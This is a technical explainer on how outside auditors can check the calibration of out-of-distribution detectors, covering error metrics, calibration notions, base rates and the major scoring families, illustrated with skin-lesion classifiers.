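# Auditing the Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Detectors Without Access to Model Internals

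## What an out-of-distribution detector reports and what an outside auditor can see

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those a machine-learning system was meant to handle. For example, a classifier that diagnoses skin lesions from images picks from a fixed list of diagnoses, so it will assign one even to a picture of a dog. The detector's job is to flag that picture before anyone acts on the diagnosis, so that the system can do something safer, such as asking a doctor to look.

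Skin-lesion classifiers are a useful running example because researchers have documented how they fail. Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, found that they make overconfident predictions on images outside their domain. Combalia (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the 25 best algorithms in a 2019 competition labelled 47.1% of the images from categories absent from the training data as malignant. In a clinic, this would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

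The benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) defines "out-of-distribution" relative to a reference distribution and adds that the system's task also matters. For example, an image of a dog is in-distribution for a pet classifier.

A detector has two parts, a scoring formula and a threshold $\tau$. The formula gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, where a higher score means that the input is more likely to be out-of-distribution. (Some papers reverse the scale.) The detector flags the input when $s(x) > \tau$. The formulas differ greatly between families of detectors. The threshold is a number that somebody chose, and much of what an auditor wants to know depends on how they chose it.

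### Two kinds of shift

An input can be unfamiliar because of what it shows or how it looks. In *semantic shift*, the input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. For a skin-lesion classifier, this could be a photo of a dog or a rare type of lesion that the training classes don't include. In *covariate shift*, the input belongs to a known class and keeps the same correct label, but its appearance or source has changed. An example is a melanoma photographed with a phone when all the training images came from a dermatoscope (a dermatologist's magnifying instrument).

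Most research aims to detect the first kind. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the same benchmark, describes semantic shift as the mainstream target, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2024 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, defines the whole task as finding samples outside the training categories.

An auditor can't interpret a stated error rate until the provider says which definition of out-of-distribution it uses. Suppose the detector flags the phone picture of the melanoma. The flag is correct if the provider's definition includes covariate shift, but it is a false alarm if the definition covers only semantic shift. That false alarm is perhaps an annoying one, since the classifier might have got the diagnosis right.

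### False alarms, misses and AUROC

The *false alarm rate* is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags. The *miss rate* is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it fails to flag, and the *detection rate* is one minus the miss rate. In symbols:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \Pr[s(X) > \tau \mid X \text{ in-distribution}]$$

$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr[s(X) \le \tau \mid X \text{ out-of-distribution}]$$

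Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more out-of-distribution inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AUROC equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

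All of these except the false alarm rate depend on the choice of out-of-distribution inputs. Pacheco and colleagues set their detectors to a false alarm rate of 5% on lesion images and then tested them on other kinds of images. Their best-known variant, running on the DenseNet-121 network, flagged 88.4% of the everyday photographs in the ImageNet collection and 76.1% of a set of skin images. On lesion types that the classifier had never trained on, the inputs that would worry a dermatologist most, its AUROC was only 0.69. Across four networks and three detection methods, the AUROC on this last test ranged from 0.52, which is close to chance, to 0.70.

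A "false positive" is an input wrongly put into the positive class, but researchers disagree about which class is positive. *OpenOOD* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat in-distribution inputs as positive. Their "FPR@95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is therefore a miss rate, the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, uses the same term for a false alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that score above the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

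The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose in-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and out-of-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. This detector's FPR@95 is 25% in the first sense and 61% in the second.

| Published figure | Positive class | Held fixed | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR@95 | in-distribution | false alarm rate, at 5% | miss rate |
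| TNR@95 | in-distribution | false alarm rate, at 5% | detection rate |
| FPR@95 | out-of-distribution | miss rate, at 5% | false alarm rate |

Papers don't always make clear which sense they mean. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies cite one another while switching between the two senses without explanation. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found the same mismatch, as well as papers that never state which class is positive. It is safer to convert every published figure into a false alarm rate or a miss rate before comparing it.

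### Three meanings of "calibrated"

A provider who calls a detector calibrated may be making any of three claims, and each calls for its own test.

The first is *threshold calibration*, which means that the realised false alarm rate equals the stated one. The provider claims something like "we flag 5% of ordinary lesion images". To set such a threshold, an engineer scores a batch of in-distribution images and picks the value that 5% of them exceed. This needs no out-of-distribution data, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes, but choosing a threshold that balances false alarms against misses does. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) reports this check for a system that draws boxes around objects in images. Across all boxes, the share flagged stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the nominal rate at every level tested.

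Some gap between the nominal and realised false alarm rates is normal even when the engineer does everything right, because the batch of images is finite. For a batch of $n$ images and a nominal rate $\alpha$, let $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. If new in-distribution images come from the same source as the batch, the realised false alarm rate follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(l, n+1-l)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 5\%$, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 images and about 0.7 with 999. A provider who used a hundred images and claims 5% in good faith could easily have a true rate of 7% or 8%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets and may fail for the particular set in use.

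The same work warns that controlling false alarms does not guarantee detection. A detector that flags a random 5% of all inputs has perfect threshold calibration but misses 95% of out-of-distribution inputs.

The second meaning is *probability calibration*, which holds when a share $p$ of the inputs given an out-of-distribution probability $p$ really is out-of-distribution. If the provider claims "this image is 80% likely to be something our system can't handle", an auditor can test this by collecting the images that received 80% and counting how many are out-of-distribution. Deciding which ones are takes human judgement and is harder than it sounds. The test applies only if the provider presents the score as a probability. Many scores are distances or similar quantities on an arbitrary scale, so they can't be tested this way.

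The third, *confidence calibration*, concerns the classifier. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if a share $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. The corresponding claim is "when our system gives a diagnosis with 90% confidence, it is right nine times out of ten". This belongs in an audit of the detector because detectors commonly use the classifier's low confidence to identify unfamiliar inputs.

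Confidence calibration on ordinary lesions doesn't carry over to a stream that also contains other kinds of images. Suppose 1,000 images all receive 90% confidence, and 900 are lesions while 100 are pictures of dogs. If the classifier is well calibrated on the lesions, 810 of those diagnoses are right. No diagnosis of a dog picture can be right, so accuracy over all 1,000 images falls to 81%.

For the second and third senses, the usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts the $n$ predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

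$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean stated probability}_b\,\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on the number of bins. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, recomputed the ECE with 5 to 50 bins, and one system's value ranged from 0.042 to 0.048. This variation is small, but a provider who quotes an ECE should still give the number of bins.

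### Why a good AUROC settles none of this

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every lesion a score between 0.90 and 0.94 and every other image a score between 0.95 and 0.99. Its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every image, so its false alarm rate is 100%. Read as probabilities, its scores are far too high for ordinary lesions, giving each one at least a 90% chance of being out-of-distribution. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the diagnoses are right.

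Real detectors show a less extreme version of this. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a well-known detector called ODIN on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of object. Against photographs of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.90 regardless of the threshold. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers. With the threshold tuned on a separate set of unfamiliar images, it missed 17%, but the false alarm rate rose to 20%. On a different collection, the 5% threshold gave a miss rate of only 4%, so even a verified false alarm rate does not determine the miss rate.

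A detector's threshold can stay in place after the model it was set for is replaced. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, studied what happens when a company replaces a neural network with a slimmed-down version of equal accuracy and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. In his set-up, the threshold sends roughly the least confident 10% of inputs to human review. He proves that, for any chosen fraction of inputs, there is a replacement that gives the same top answer on every input but reverses the accept-or-review decision on that fraction. In the experiments where he measured this with closely matched networks, the swap changed 7% to 10% of decisions. Kim studied confidence thresholds, but scores can cross a fixed line in the same way in any detector with a frozen threshold. An auditor's finding about false alarms therefore holds for one version of the model, and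 a provider can invalidate it with an update that leaves accuracy unchanged.

### How often a flag is right

People who use a detector tend to ask a different question from any of the above: given that it flagged this image, how likely is the image to be out-of-distribution? The answer depends on the *base rate* $\pi$, the share of production inputs that are out-of-distribution. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr[\text{out-of-distribution} \mid \text{flag}] = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false alarm rate}}$$

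If a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 95% of its flags are correct in a benchmark where half the images are out-of-distribution. In a clinic where 1% of images are out-of-distribution, the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 out-of-distribution images in a set of 10,000, along with 495 of the 9,900 ordinary lesions. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.9%.

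*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect in an unrelated field, using a detector that scanned stock-index futures for price jumps caused by official economic announcements. Its detections could be checked against the actual announcement dates. On a set of dates that all had announcements, none of the detections were false. The share of false detections was 9% on a set where 82% of dates had announcements, and 82% on a set where about 10% did. Averaging the success rates from the first two sets would have predicted that 95.5% of detections on the third were real. The actual figure was 18.3%, and the formula above predicted 17.7%.

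An out-of-distribution detector's false alarm rate carries over from one setting to another as long as the ordinary inputs stay the same, but its detection rate changes with the kind of unfamiliar input, as the skin-lesion results show. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that both rates carry over, while the share of flags that are correct does not, therefore only partly applies to these detectors. An auditor who uses a benchmark's detection rate in the formula is guessing which kinds of unfamiliar input will appear in production.

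Probability calibration also depends on the base rate. If a provider fits probabilities on an equal mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, a flag from the detector above may come with a stated probability of 95%. That probability is correct for the mix but six times too high in the clinic, even if the scores and the threshold are unchanged.

### The auditor's position

An outside auditor typically has no access to the model's weights or training data. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish white-box access (the whole model), gray-box access (some internal representations) and black-box access (only sending inputs and reading outputs). The auditor here has black-box access and usually pays for each query. Zhang and colleagues assume that the output is a list of class probabilities. Commercial systems may return less or more than this, and what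 they return determines which claims an auditor can check.

With the *flag alone*, the auditor can test threshold calibration by submitting in-distribution images and counting the flags. If the stated false-alarm rate is 5%, then 1,000 images should produce about 50 flags, give or take 14. The auditor can also estimate the miss rate on unfamiliar images of their choosing. Without a score, they can't tell how close an image came to the threshold or which images a different threshold would have flagged.

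With the *detector score*, an auditor can evaluate the detector at every threshold and compute the AUROC. If the provider presents the score as a probability, the auditor can also test its calibration. But a score can be less useful than a flag for checking the false alarm rate, because if the provider keeps the threshold secret, the auditor has no stated operating point to check.

*Class probabilities* let an auditor who has the correct diagnoses test confidence calibration. They reveal the detector's behaviour only when the provider has disclosed that the detector is a rule applied to those probabilities, such as "flag when the highest one is below 0.6". An auditor can always build their own detector from the probabilities, but its error rates are not those of the provider's detector.

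*Raw logits* are the numbers that the network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax discards only the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some detector formulas use that level, and an auditor who has the logits can recompute them, but can't test calibration in any further sense.

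| Output | Threshold calibration | Probability calibration | Confidence calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | yes | no | no |
| Detector score | if the threshold is public | if the score is a stated probability | no |
| Class probabilities | if the detector is a public rule on them | if that rule yields a stated probability | yes |
| Raw logits | as above, for more kinds of rule | as above, for more kinds of rule | yes, after softmax |

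These outputs can come in any combination, and an auditor is best off with the flag, the score, and the class probabilities.

Every "yes" for threshold calibration also depends on a *reference set*, a collection of images that stands for in-distribution data. Without the training data, the auditor has to gather one or accept one from the provider. Suppose the provider claims a 5% false alarm rate, but the detector flags 9% of the auditor's 1,000 lesion images. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. The threshold may be wrong, or the auditor's images may come from a different camera or mix of patients than the provider had in mind. The auditor can't determine which from the flags alone.

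## The main families of detectors and what their scores measure

Most detectors reuse numbers that a classifier computes anyway. The network first turns an image into a *feature vector* $h$, usually several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. Its last layer turns the features into one logit per class, $z = Wh + b$, using weights $W$ and biases $b$ learned in training. Softmax then turns the logits into class probabilities:

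$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Detectors differ mainly in which of these stages they use. As before, higher scores indicate out-of-distribution inputs, so some scores below have the opposite sign from the original papers.

### Scores from class probabilities and logits

The simplest detector uses the *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

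$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed ranking inputs by the classifier's top probability. They warned against reading this score as a confidence, because a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. To use the score, the provider needs only the classifier and a batch of in-distribution images for setting the threshold.

*Entropy*, $s(x) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, uses all the probabilities. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when $K$ classes share it equally. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy. Its results were close to those of the maximum softmax probability.

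Both scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to pick. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this differs from how likely the input is to come from outside the training distribution. For example, a lesion that could be either of two known types gets a high score despite being in-distribution, while a dog picture gets a low score if its colours and edges match what the network uses to recognise melanoma.

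Ambiguous but ordinary inputs become a bigger problem as the number of similar classes grows. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) describes the *maximum logit* score, $s(x) = -\max_c z_c$, as a response to this problem. If two nearly identical classes both have a logit of 9 and the rest are far lower, the top probability is only about 50%, but the maximum logit is still 9.

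The *energy* score combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_c e^{z_c/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced this score for ordinary classifiers. It is a smooth version of the maximum logit, because the largest logit dominates the sum.

### One input with three logits

Suppose a classifier with three lesion types gives image A the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The entropy is

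$$0.844 \times 0.170 + 0.114 \times 2.170 + 0.042 \times 3.170 = 0.524$$

where the second number in each product is minus the logarithm of the probability. The energy is $-\ln 64.71 = -4.17$.

Suppose image B has logits of 9, 7 and 6, each 5 higher than image A's. Each exponential is then $e^5$ times larger, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
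| Logits | 4, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 6 |
| Class probabilities | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| 1 − maximum softmax | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Entropy | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| −Maximum logit | −4 | −9 |
| Energy | −4.17 | −9.17 |

An energy detector with a threshold of −6 flags image A and accepts image B. An auditor who sees only class probabilities cannot predict these results, however precisely the provider reports the probabilities.

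Liu and colleagues give an example in which energy separates two inputs more clearly than top probability does. Their classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to an image of a kind it was trained on and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data, because training lowers the energy of training inputs.

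The usual training loss doesn't guarantee that energy separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. For an input with correct class $y$, the loss is $-z_y + \ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$, and adding the same constant to all of that input's logits leaves it unchanged. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and class probabilities on every input but very different energies. If energy does separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, it does so because of how trained networks tend to behave.

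Logits can also include offsets unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits than others on in-distribution data. Its energy component therefore subtracts each class's average logit, measured on a calibration set, before computing the energy. To compute this component, an outsider would need those averages as well as the logits.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

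ODIN, the detector whose thresholds the previous section examined, adds two steps to the maximum softmax probability. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. They then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x \ln \max_c p_c(x;T)\bigr)$$

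The detector runs the altered image $\tilde{x}$ through the network and uses $1 - \max_c p_c(\tilde{x};T)$ as the score. Altering the image helps because it tends to raise the top probability more for in-distribution images than for others.

With a large temperature, the probabilities are almost equal. At $T = 1000$, image A's top probability falls from 0.844 to 0.3339, barely above one third. For $K$ classes the approximate value is

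$$\max_c p_c(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{K\,T}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The score thus measures how far the largest logit stands above the average, and nobody should read it as a confidence. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) recounts that researchers came to see this move back towards the logits as the key to ODIN's success, which led to the maximum-logit detectors. The two aren't equivalent, though. Images A and B have the same temperature-scaled score, because adding a constant doesn't change the gap between the largest logit and the average.

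An auditor who knows $T$ can therefore compute the temperature-scaled probabilities from the ordinary ones by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one. Rounding can make the resulting score inaccurate, because at high temperatures the score depends on the logarithms of even very small probabilities. A provider that reports three decimal places rounds both 0.0001 and 0.000001 to zero.

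The pixel step is harder to reproduce because it needs the gradient, which is computed inside the network. An outsider could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but each value would take a query, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values.

ODIN also needs tuning. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ from ten values and $\varepsilon$ from 21, using 1,000 held-out images from each out-of-distribution collection they tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. Still, this procedure requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which a clinic can't provide in advance. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the search for $\varepsilon$ to use only in-distribution data. An auditor should ask which procedure a provider used before relying on its stated detection rate.

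The best settings also depend on which part of the network the detector uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) deliberately chose the temperature and pixel change that made the softmax score perform worst, and found that these settings improved detection from the network's earlier layers.

### Distances between feature vectors

A second family ignores the logits and measures how far an input's feature vector lies from those of the training images.

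The *Mahalanobis distance* treats each class as a cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. To set it up, the provider runs the training images through the network, averages the feature vectors of each class to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest centre:

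$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. For two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 100, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, and the same deviation in the second adds 0.25.

Real features don't quite follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the feature vectors of each class for normality, and the vectors failed the test. Inverting the matrix can also be numerically unstable, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the method had numerical problems with 1,000 classes.

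Sun and colleagues' alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It works as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image, scale each to length one, and store them all.
2. Compute and scale the feature vector of the new image in the same way.
3. Measure its distance to every stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Use the distance to the $k$-th nearest vector as the score.

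For a training set of 50,000 images with 512 features each, the provider must store 25.6 million numbers. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a ten-class problem and $k = 200$ for a hundred-class one, choosing from ten values between 1 and 5,000. A large $k$ can cause errors on rare classes. If $k = 50$ and only 30 training images show a particular lesion type, the 50th neighbour of any new example must belong to a different type, so the detector may flag these lesions even though they are in-distribution.

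*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the usual threshold, the $k$-th neighbour distance that a share $\alpha$ of the reference images exceed. This threshold may be too low if the reference images are also the network's training images. Networks fit their training images unusually well, so new lesion images tend to lie farther from the reference images, and the realised false alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$. Setting the threshold on separate calibration images avoids this problem.

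Feature distances measure how unusual an input is in the network's own feature space. Li and colleagues object that a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. A network that separates lesion types by colour and border may not represent texture, so a rare lesion that differs only in texture can fall in the middle of a cluster of familiar lesions. Changing the distance formula can't fix this, because the features don't contain the difference.

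### ViM, a hybrid of features and logits

Some information in the features never reaches the logits. If a network has 512 features and 10 classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced *virtual-logit matching* (ViM), which combines information from the features and the logits.

The provider first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the biases drop out, and then finds the $D$ directions in which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside these directions is its *residual* $r$. It is usually small for in-distribution images. ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class and computes that class's softmax probability:

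$$z_0 = \alpha\,\lVert r\rVert, \qquad s(x) = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. It is the average maximum logit over a sample of training images divided by their average residual length. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the usual choices of $D$: 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048, and half the number of features for smaller ones.

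If image A has a virtual logit of 3, its ViM score is $20.1/(20.1+64.7) = 0.24$. With a virtual logit of 5 and the same three real logits, the score is 0.70. Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this score gives the same order as ranking them by $z_0 + E(x)$, the virtual logit plus the energy. An outsider with the logits can compute the energy but not the virtual logit.

The ViM score is not the probability that an input is out-of-distribution, though a provider might present it as one because it lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a softmax. The constant $\alpha$ scales the virtual logit so that its average over the training images equals that of the largest real logit. If the two logits are equal for a confidently classified training image, its ViM score is close to 0.5, even though the image is in-distribution.

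Li and colleagues' objection to feature distances applies here too. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same logits and residual.

### Changing how the classifier trains

The detectors so far work with a finished classifier. Other methods change the training so that a score works better afterwards.

*Outlier exposure* adds a collection of unrelated images to the training data and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss has two parts:

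$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f(x),y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f(x'),u)\bigr]$$

CE is the cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. A classifier with three lesion types would learn to assign each type a probability of one third when given a picture of furniture. Liu and colleagues instead use energy, penalising ordinary images with energy above a limit $m_\text{in}$ and outliers with energy below a higher limit $m_\text{out}$.

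*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves what this second version measures. In the ideal solution, energy is a linear function of the probability that an input came from the ordinary training images rather than the outlier collection. Rearranging the result gives

$$\Pr[\text{outlier} \mid x] = \frac{E(x) - m_\text{in}}{m_\text{out} - m_\text{in}}$$

For example, if the limits are −10 and −4, an energy of −7 corresponds to 50%. Unlike most scores, this one can naturally be read as a probability. But the probability applies to the mix of ordinary images and outliers used in training, so it depends on the proportion of outliers in that mix and on which outliers were chosen. If the ordinary images are lesions and the outliers are furniture and landscapes, the detector learns to tell lesions from furniture and landscapes, which may not help it recognize other unfamiliar inputs.

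A provider can also train the classifier with an extra "none of these" class, which has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. When there are no real outliers, some methods make artificial ones, for instance by sampling from sparse regions of the feature space, as Lu and colleagues describe in their survey.

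*Logit normalisation* needs no outliers. Once a classifier gets a training image right, it can keep lowering its loss by making all the logits larger. Doubling image A's logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the top probability from 84% to 98% without changing the order of the classes. Logit normalisation removes this shortcut by dividing the logits by their overall length $\lVert z\rVert$, and by a temperature $\tau$, before computing the loss:

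$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

Image A and its doubled version now have the same loss. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that, as a side effect, the features collapse into a few directions, which makes them less useful for other scores. Their version divides the logits by the average distance between the feature vector and the boundaries separating the predicted class from the others, and it has no temperature to tune.

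None of these training methods is a complete detector, because the provider still has to choose a score and a threshold. An auditor who knows only that a system uses logit normalisation therefore doesn't know what it computes when an image arrives.

### Generative and density-based detectors

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images without class labels. The obvious score is $s(x) = -\ln p(x)$, which is high for images to which the model assigns low probability.

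Li and colleagues explain why this can go wrong even with a perfect model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is only the denominator. In their example, in-distribution inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and out-of-distribution inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The values 3 and −3 get the same score because they are equally improbable under the first distribution. But the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, so 3 is about 55 times more probable under the second distribution than the first, while −3 is about 3,000 times less probable.

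High density can also be misleading in itself. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In a standard normal distribution with that many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from it. In practice, models trained on photographs of objects often assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to their own training images.

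Researchers have tried several corrections to likelihood scores. *Typicality* tests flag inputs whose log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. A complexity correction adjusts for how well an image compresses, because simple images tend to get high likelihoods. Another approach trains several models and penalises inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. Reconstruction detectors do not use likelihoods. They damage or compress the image, have a model restore it, and use the difference from the original as the score.

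*The Signal in the Noise*, the 2026 paper that the previous section cited on thresholds, replaces the likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test. It uses a *continuous normalising flow*, a model that turns random noise into images through a reversible process. Running the process backwards turns an image into a list of $D$ numbers. If the image is in-distribution and the model is good, these should look like $D$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The method, called SITN, checks this in four steps:

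1. Sort the numbers $Z_{(1)} \le \dots \le Z_{(D)}$ and measure how far they depart from a normal distribution with the Anderson–Darling statistic,

$$S_\text{AD} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Bigl[\ln\Phi(Z_{(i)}) + \ln\bigl(1-\Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

2. Compute the power spectrum of the numbers, which shows any repeating patterns, and divide its standard deviation by its mean. The result, $S_\text{CV}$, is about 1 for pure noise and larger if the numbers are correlated.
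3. Convert each statistic into its rank among in-distribution calibration images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the larger rank as the score.
4. Set the threshold on a second, separate set of calibration images.

The last step is needed because the larger of two ranks is not a rank. If the two statistics were independent, flagging every score above 0.95 would give a false alarm rate of $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$, almost twice the intended 5%.

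The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $n$ calibration images split into two equal halves give a false alarm rate of at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

This guarantee is loose. With 5,000 images, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 20%. The realised rate in the paper's experiments was close to the nominal one. This is expected because, once the first half of the images has fixed the score, the false alarm rate at the threshold set on the second half roughly follows the Beta distribution from the previous section, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points. An auditor who is told that a false alarm rate is "provably controlled" should therefore ask what upper limit the proof gives.

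SITN also gives high scores to some ordinary images with large areas of plain background, because its flow has trouble turning those areas into proper noise. The score measures how well an image fits this particular flow, and part of any misfit comes from the flow's own limitations.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

CLIP is a model that places images and text in a shared feature space, so that an image lies close to a caption that describes it. To build a detector, the provider writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a melanoma", and computes its text vector. For each new image, it computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the image vector and every text vector. One score is the negative of the highest similarity. Another, *maximum concept matching*, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the highest resulting value, as the maximum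 softmax probability does. *In or Out?* notes that a temperature is optional in the softmax.

The temperature greatly changes the softmax values. Similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 give a top value of 35% without a temperature and 99% with a temperature of 0.01. As before, adding a constant to every similarity leaves the softmax values unchanged. An image with similarities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12 matches every caption less well but gets the same softmax values, so only the highest similarity distinguishes the two images.

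This kind of detector needs no training images, only class names, though Lu and colleagues also describe versions that learn from a few examples or a full training set. It also changes the meaning of "out-of-distribution". CLIP has seen an enormous range of pictures, probably including many dogs, so a dog counts as out-of-distribution only because it is missing from the provider's list of names. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, say that such models have significantly shifted the field's definitions and benchmarks. The list of names and the exact captions are therefore part of the claim an auditor tests.

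### Detectors that update themselves

Lu and colleagues distinguish detectors that stay fixed after deployment from *test-time* methods, which use incoming inputs to improve detection. A test-time method might adjust the model, the stored feature vectors or the threshold. Its score for an image then depends on which images came before.

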